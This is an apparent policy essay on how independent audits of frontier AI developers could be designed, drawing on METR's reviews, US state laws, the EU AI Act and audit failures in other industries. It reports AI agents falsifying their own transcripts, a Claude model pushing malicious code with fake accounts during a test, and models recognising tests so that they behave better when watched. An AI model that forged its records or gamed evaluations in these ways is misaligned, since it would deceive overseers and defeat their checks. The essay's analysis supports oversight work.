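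METR doesn't accept payment for such work, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. METR disclosed this, and the usage probably cost OpenAI less than that. But if OpenAI had been unwilling to provide it, METR would have had to find the money elsewhere or examine far fewer transcripts.

METR also writes that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its substantive claims. The reforms that worked in Gujarat wouldn't solve this, because a company could still refuse to let in an auditor who is paid a fixed fee from a common pool. Auditors need a right of access, guaranteed by law or by a contract that is hard to cancel. According to The Decoder, METR wants independently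 led investigations after every serious incident.

The inquiry also found that some agents had worked out how to falsify their own transcripts by making a different command appear in place of the one they had run. Auditors of factories don't have this problem. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such changes, all of them small. The records an auditor most wants to read may therefore come from a system that has a motive and some ability to alter them. Developers should keep a second log that agents can't reach, and auditors should compare it with the transcripts.

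### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Access to documents and logs isn't enough if staff are afraid to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

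The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both sides could be partly right, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the messages and the rules. But the effect on future audits doesn't depend entirely on who is right, because employees who have read the news may give evaluators shorter answers to protect themselves.

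The companies could reduce this risk by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator and through which channel. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, which is a good rule if managers stick to it. An evaluator's contract could also require the company to report any disciplinary action against anyone the evaluator has interviewed, and to let a neutral person review the case. Without safeguards like these, an evaluator can't tell whether an uneventful interview means that nothing is wrong.

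### Methods that transfer from other industries

Auditors of AI developers lack the slow-changing products and long-developed standards that auditors of valves and fisheries work with. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes its model or the software around it. METR published its October review 97 days after the date the risk assessment applied to, and by then Anthropic had released newer models.

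They suggest that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. Automated checks would track whatever changes quickly, a new release or serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and periodic audits would cover slower matters such as governance. METR has also moved away from judging one model at release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. METR (2026) considers repeating such company-wide assessments more promising for misalignment than release-time testing. This seems right, since permissions to approve a release or copy a model file change less often than the model does.

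There is also no settled standard to audit against. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors design tests differently, which makes the results hard to compare. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An auditor can still check a developer against its own promises. Scheme owners could also write requirements now for things other industries already understand, such as access controls, incident reports and the dates of approvals. They should probably wait before requiring a particular test for dangerous abilities, because models may soon make it useless.

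The market is also tiny. An auditor with five clients loses a fifth of its business if one leaves, so the threat of losing a client affects it much more than it would a firm with 50. Few organisations have the expertise, and many of the people who do have worked for a developer or might like to. Rules on who appoints and pays the auditor could reduce the pressure on auditors, but they wouldn't increase the number of specialists. However, a small market makes some checks easier, because auditors can examine every leading developer each year instead of choosing ten sites out of a hundred. A second team could also re-audit part of every report at a cost that would be trivial for companies of this size.

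### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a laboratory test. If the model then behaves better than usual, auditors can learn little from the results about what it will do for customers or inside the company.

Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in 2 percent of suitable situations, but recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. An auditor who runs 100 tests has an 82 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the model never recognised a test, the chance would be 13 percent. The auditor can make up for this by running ten times as many tests, but more tests don't help if the model recognises all of them.

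Developers and evaluators both take seriously the possibility that a model's awareness of being tested weakens the results. This was the main reason METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic when it reviewed the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Anthropic's risk report listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

A dispute from October shows how hard it is to interpret good behaviour in a test. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer who maintained it. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from recognising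 the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

There are several partial solutions:

- Auditors can build tests from real tasks, so that fewer details give them away.
- They can read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning for a related purpose, and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But a model could recognise a test without writing this down.
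- They can study the inside of the model for signs of recognition, which requires deeper access and methods that are still imperfect.
- They can check how the model behaves in ordinary use. This is the equivalent of driving the Volkswagens on real roads.

The last is the most convincing, because the model has no test to recognise. It requires good logs, permission to read them and safeguards for customers' privacy. It works poorly for rare disasters, which may not appear in any log until it is too late to prevent them. Auditors will have to assess those risks by combining imperfect tests with evidence about what the model can do and what would stop it, as METR did when it based its opinion mainly on limited capabilities.

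### Certificates that already exist

A company can already get its management of AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. Like ISO 9001, it is a management-system standard. It requires a firm to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and keep improving its management system. It applies to a bank that uses a chatbot as well as to the company that trained the model. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including what their auditors must know about AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, so auditors follow the usual method of checking samples, recording nonconformities and visiting every year.

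The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities and doesn't require the auditor to test a frontier model for dangerous ones. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. A year later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside organisation's systems in the fourth of the incidents described above. This doesn't show that the certification body did poor work, because a company with a well-run management system can still have a badly configured test.

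AIUC-1 assesses the product more directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, introduced it in 2025 for businesses that sell such agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society, and combines a review of the seller's controls with repeated technical tests of the agent.

Sellers often pair AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 report. For an AI agent that answers customers' questions about their bills, a buyer could learn from the SOC 2 report how the seller protects its computer systems, and from AIUC-1 whether the agent invents answers, leaks data or takes unauthorised actions. But most sellers rent the underlying model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The buyer would not normally learn from either document how that developer trained the model, who can copy the model's files,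 what the developer's staff let the model do, or whether the developer followed its own safety framework.

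## Rules for auditors of AI developers

Lawmakers have begun to write rules for audits of AI developers. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In September, California passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither law requires anyone to hire an auditor. The same month, six companies promised outside audits in an accord at the White House. The European Union relies more on its own officials.

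| | Illinois | California | White House accord | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The developer for its own tests, the European Commission for official ones |
| Who pays | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | The same | Left open | Whoever appoints |
| Standard | The law's duties and the developer's own safety framework | State law and recognised industry standards | The developer's own controls | The Act's duties, plus the code for companies that signed it |
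| Access | All materials the auditor reasonably needs | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps | Left open | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report | None required | Reports go to a committee of the board | Some summaries of the developer's own reports |
| Supervision of the auditor | None | Registration, and state designation for IVOs | None | The code describes who is qualified, but there is no register |
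| Sanctions | Fines for the developer of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Removal of the auditor from the register | None | Fines for the developer of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the state Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

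Each developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, such as how it assesses dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from its own use of models. It must also follow the framework, and the auditor checks whether it did. But the law sets no maximum level of risk, so if a developer commits to little in its framework, an honest auditor may have to report that the developer complied.

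The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer can still replace an auditor after a bad report. The law sets no limit on how many years an auditor can serve and no waiting period before an auditor takes a job with the developer. It also doesn't specify whether selling the developer other services counts as a financial interest.

Auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, along with other materials they reasonably need. The law doesn't expressly mention interviews with staff or tests of the models. The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The law protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but it doesn't list the outside auditor. This omission is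 awkward because contact with METR was part of the dispute over the dismissals at OpenAI.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. An official would presumably need some other legal power to read the redacted text.

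The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. The fines apply to developers that skip the audit, make false statements about risk or break their own frameworks. The law itself sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

### California's two laws

California's legislators repeatedly tried to require AI audits. *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) shows that two bills from 2025, including the state's main frontier AI law, lost their audit requirements before they passed. In 2026, legislators wrote rules for the auditors instead.

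The enacted text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. An IVO can charge a developer market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO has to report every year on its methods and any changes in its funding, but not on what it found at the companies it audited. Many summaries of SB 813 describe a draft that would have created a commission to write two tiers of AI safety standards, but the enacted text has no commission.

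The law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. If someone sues a developer over harm, an audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an earlier version would have protected developers from such lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards. Without that protection, developers have less reason to seek certification, but also less reason to look for a lenient certifier.

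AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law unless they have registered. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains both the final text and summaries of earlier versions, which had stricter limits on moving between auditors and developers:

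| | Earlier draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a job with the audited company | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned only while the person is taking part in the audit |
| Auditing a recent employer | Banned if the company had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months | Banned for 12 months, but only for people who had a material role in the subject of the audit |

Under the final rules, an auditor can discuss a job with the developer the day after the audit ends. Legislators may have worried that a longer ban would keep scarce specialists out of auditing. People in this field do move to developers quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report on implementing California's frontier AI law, lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic and one adviser who has since joined OpenAI. A longer ban for the lead auditor alone would cover the person with the most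 influence over the audit report and leave everyone else free to move.

AB 1405 has some good features that Illinois lacks. Auditors have to list what they couldn't assess and any material gaps in their access. They can't judge systems they helped design. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and an audit firm can't punish an employee who does so. An engineer like the one at TÜV SÜD, who doubted that his company could approve the dam at Brumadinho, would have somewhere to report his concerns.

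Both states want auditors to recommend improvements, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids management-system auditors from doing. California exempts licensed accountants from several of its rules if they follow their profession's own rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

Other governments are considering similar rules. AI Frontiers reports that Virginia has told a state commission to study IVOs and that Connecticut has created a pilot in which officials may approve up to five. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, but it hasn't become law.

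### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 has the signatures of executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
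- A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the accord as only "a start".

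Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules would probably bring it business, but anyone can confirm these omissions by reading the accord.

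The companies also agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards. A group this small could put pressure on a careless member, as the nuclear operators did through their institute. But those operators also had an insurer that charged more for badly run plants and a federal agency that could shut them down. So far, the accord more closely resembles the early version of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, which had no sanctions.

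### The EU's timetable and code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They have to test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The dates have caused some confusion, because the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software for hiring, follow a separate timetable:

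- The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025.
- The European Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.
- Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The Act doesn't require a yearly audit by a private firm. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the model and its source code. It can also restrict or withdraw a model. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion, which is 400 times the maximum fine in Illinois for one repeat violation.

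The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models. The two main exceptions are when a model is as safe as one the company has already assessed, and when the company has made a reasonable effort to find a qualified evaluator and failed. Without the second exception, a shortage of evaluators could hold up every new model, but the exception also leaves developers with little to gain from helping to increase the supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined.

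### Licensed verifiers in competition

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposes "regulatory markets", in which developers have to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. The government sets the outcomes, and the competing regulators work out how to achieve and check them. AI Frontiers summarises the argument that legislators understand the technology less well than developers do and that fixed rules go out of date, whereas private regulators are closer to the technology and competition gives them a reason to keep improving their methods.

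Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, promotes a voluntary version. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that one organisation should build a model, another should test it and a third should set the standard. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom author, compares the verifier's work to a car crash test rather than to an audit of whether the company kept its word.

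This addresses a weakness of the Illinois law, since a crash test can fail a car even if its maker kept every promise. But nobody can stage AI disasters repeatedly, as a test centre does with car crashes. The government would also struggle to tell which private regulators were doing badly, because even a lax one could easily go ten years without a disaster.

Developers would notice within months which private regulator was easier to satisfy. Regulators could then compete by being lenient, as New York's licensed garages did when they passed cars that should have failed. The state could cancel a lax regulator's licence, but only if it re-audited enough of the regulator's work to detect the problem. To do that, it would need much of the expertise that the private market was supposed to replace.

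### Liability insurance

The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. The insurer can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it.

The institute (LawAI) adds an argument based on fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but ignores that benefit when deciding how much to spend. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house, so it has a reason to pay for fire-safety research or inspections.

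The insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat to insurers being unable to see which models their customers run or whether the safety controls those customers describe exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS argues that even then insurers had not developed a way to verify customers' security.

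Making insurance compulsory would create demand, but insurers would still need someone to inspect the developer. Insurance therefore works better as a way to choose and pay auditors than as a substitute for them. An insurer also has little reason to prevent losses beyond its policy limit, which a catastrophe could exceed. Illinois counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in damage, or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Insurers would also have to guess what to charge, because there are only a handful of developers to insure and no past catastrophes to learn from.

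### Compulsory testing and public bodies

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the government to regulate frontier models like aircraft. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he calls for qualified third parties to test every model above a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In 2024, Anthropic was more cautious and argued that companies and governments should first experiment to find out which tests were useful.

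The best argument for this proposal is that a test before release can prevent harm, while a yearly audit mostly detects it afterwards. The proposal could be right even if strict rules suit a rich company like Anthropic better than its smaller rivals. The larger problem is technical, because engineers understand much less about why AI models fail than about why wings break, and a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. A release test also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company before release. Aviation regulators also rely heavily on manufacturers to check their own aircraft, as the delegated approvals for the 737 MAX showed.

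The US government has already held back models without a testing law. In June 2026, it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before letting them return, according to Forlini (2026). It also worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6. In August, officials discussed a model evaluation framework with several companies but didn't publish it, so outsiders can't judge whether the government asks the right questions or treats all developers equally.

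*Public vs Private Bodies* (Merlin Stein and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems from other industries and recommends dividing the work. Public bodies would take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision would check governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

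This division makes sense, because a government body doesn't depend on the developer for future work and can handle information about weapons that a private firm perhaps shouldn't have. But Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees for this, and governments would have to compete for them with companies that pay far more. A public body can also come under political pressure to favour a national champion or punish a company the government dislikes.

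### Whether the standards are ready

Business groups say it is too early to rely on audits. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. TechNet also warned that states were writing rules that could conflict.

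They are largely right about the state of the field, but their letter opposed a bill that would have begun to register auditors and hold them to rules of conduct. The field could stay undeveloped for a long time if auditors have to wait for standards and nobody writes standards until there are auditors.

Auditors can do some checks with existing methods, such as checking who can copy a model's files. A law can require the checks that auditors know how to do and treat the rest as published opinions that include the evaluator's doubts. Illinois comes fairly close to this with a bill that OpenAI and Anthropic supported.

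### What older schemes predict for yearly audits

Under a design roughly like Illinois's, each developer hires and pays an auditor, who reports once a year on whether the developer followed the law and its own framework. Most of these steps have counterparts in older schemes.

**Choosing the auditor.** Gujarat's plants also chose and paid their auditors, who falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract can still profit from leniency. AI auditors are unlikely to invent test results, because a developer's own staff could expose them. They are more likely to give the developer the benefit of the doubt on questions of judgement, such as whether a safeguard is "adequate".

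Companies that write their own controls for SOC 2 reports have a reason to promise little, and AI developers will have the same reason once an auditor checks their promises. A developer that now commits to finishing a test before release may later commit only to "appropriate" testing. Illinois makes such changes easier to notice by requiring developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anyone can test this prediction by counting the dates, numbers and named tests in each framework in 2027 and again in 2029 to see whether the count falls.

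**Collecting evidence.** Auditors will mostly read what the developer provides, on the developer's premises. TÜV Rheinland missed the breast implant fraud at PIP because its auditors didn't compare gel purchases with production. AI auditors will have to compare usage logs with test reports in the same way, and restrictions on notes and copies will make that harder. Auditors will probably catch missing documents and tests done in the wrong order, but miss things that staff know and never wrote down.

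**Grading the findings.** Illinois asks auditors whether the developer has "substantially complied" and what its "material deviations" were. Both phrases let an auditor understate a serious failure. Medicare's private accreditors reported 21 denials for 1,186 hospital surveys in 2021, or 1.8 percent. If AI auditors gave negative overall verdicts at the same rate, there would be an 87 percent chance that all eight developers passed in a given year. A year of clean reports would therefore be weak evidence that the developers were behaving well.

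A yearly audit report can describe models that the developer has already replaced. Illinois partly makes up for this by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, publish information about each new model, and normally send the state a summary of risks from their internal use of models every three months. But no auditor has to check those summaries when they arrive.

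**Punishing violations.** A developer at the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Suppose it could gain $20 million by skipping some tests and releasing a model early, and auditors had a 30 percent chance of finding out. The fine would have to be about $67 million to remove the financial incentive. Publishing the finding could hurt the developer more than the fine if large customers or investors cared about it. This kind of pressure worked for the nuclear operators, whose insurer saw their grades, but much less well for Responsible Care.

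Illinois does not register auditors or order re-audits, so a lenient report may go unnoticed until something goes badly wrong. From 2029, California will be able to investigate complaints against registered auditors, but someone has to suspect a report is false before they can complain about it.

Judging by the record, auditors will probably write favourable reports that identify some real but minor breaches and seldom challenge a developer's main claims about risk. This may be too pessimistic, because AI developers get far more attention from journalists, researchers and rivals than a textile plant in Gujarat does, and Illinois requires them to publish much of each report. METR has also publicly disagreed with a developer that could have ended METR's access. But companies that invite METR in do so voluntarily, and a law has to work for developers that would rather not be audited.

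### What would change the prediction

The law could require AI auditing to adopt the changes that worked in combination in Gujarat. The likely costs can be illustrated with invented but plausible figures. If six qualified auditors served the eight developers, and each audit cost $2 million and took ten specialists three months, auditing every developer once a year would cost $16 million and need the equivalent of 20 full-time specialists.

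| Change | Effect on the prediction | Cost with so few auditors |
|---|---|---|
| A pooled fund pays the auditors | Developers can't offer a higher fee or threaten to withhold it | Little extra money, but someone has to set the fees and collect them |
| A public body assigns auditors at random | A lenient auditor can't attract clients by being lenient | Time to learn each company, and more conflicts of interest to screen for |
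| A second team re-audits a fifth of each report | Auditors risk exposure every year | About $3.2 million and four more full-time specialists |

A pooled fund would be the easiest to set up. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, so the state could collect audit fees the same way. One developer, Anthropic, has proposed pooled or government funding for evaluators. But the fund alone would change little, because a developer that chose its own auditor could still drop a strict one.

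Random assignment would remove that threat. If one of the six auditors is lenient, several developers could choose it in a free market, while random assignment would give it one or two. Some auditors couldn't be assigned to certain developers because they would have friends or former colleagues there. Developers may also object to giving an auditor they didn't choose access to their most valuable secrets. Three-year assignments would reduce the disruption to two or three new pairings a year. A developer could object to an auditor for stated security reasons, and the public body would make the final decision.

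Re-audits would probably do the most to keep auditors honest, but they would also strain the supply of auditors the most. With six audit firms, each would soon be checking others that had recently checked it, which encourages them to be lenient with each other. A public body with even ten technical staff could do the re-audits instead and would keep some expertise inside the government. For re-audits to be possible, the law would have to let auditors keep copies of their evidence in a secure place where the second team could examine them.

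Penalties for auditors are harder to design in such a small market. Few specialist firms could pay a fine large enough to outweigh five years of fees. The state could remove a dishonest auditor from the register, but the other five would then have to cover all eight developers, so officials might hesitate to do it. Leaving the firm out of the draw for a year, or barring the person who signed the false report, would be a more credible penalty.

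With all three changes, the audits would cost about $19 million a year under these assumptions, up from $16 million. That is less than half a percent of the developers' combined revenue, even if each only just met the Illinois threshold. The shortage of specialists matters more than the money, so a state could start with the largest developers and the riskiest questions, and expand as more people learn the work.

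These reforms would not stop developers from making vague promises. To prevent that, Illinois would have to set minimum requirements, such as tests that every developer must finish before its staff can use a new model widely. It would also have to raise its fines. Otherwise, a fine resulting from an honest auditor's report would still cost a developer less than a short delay to a release.
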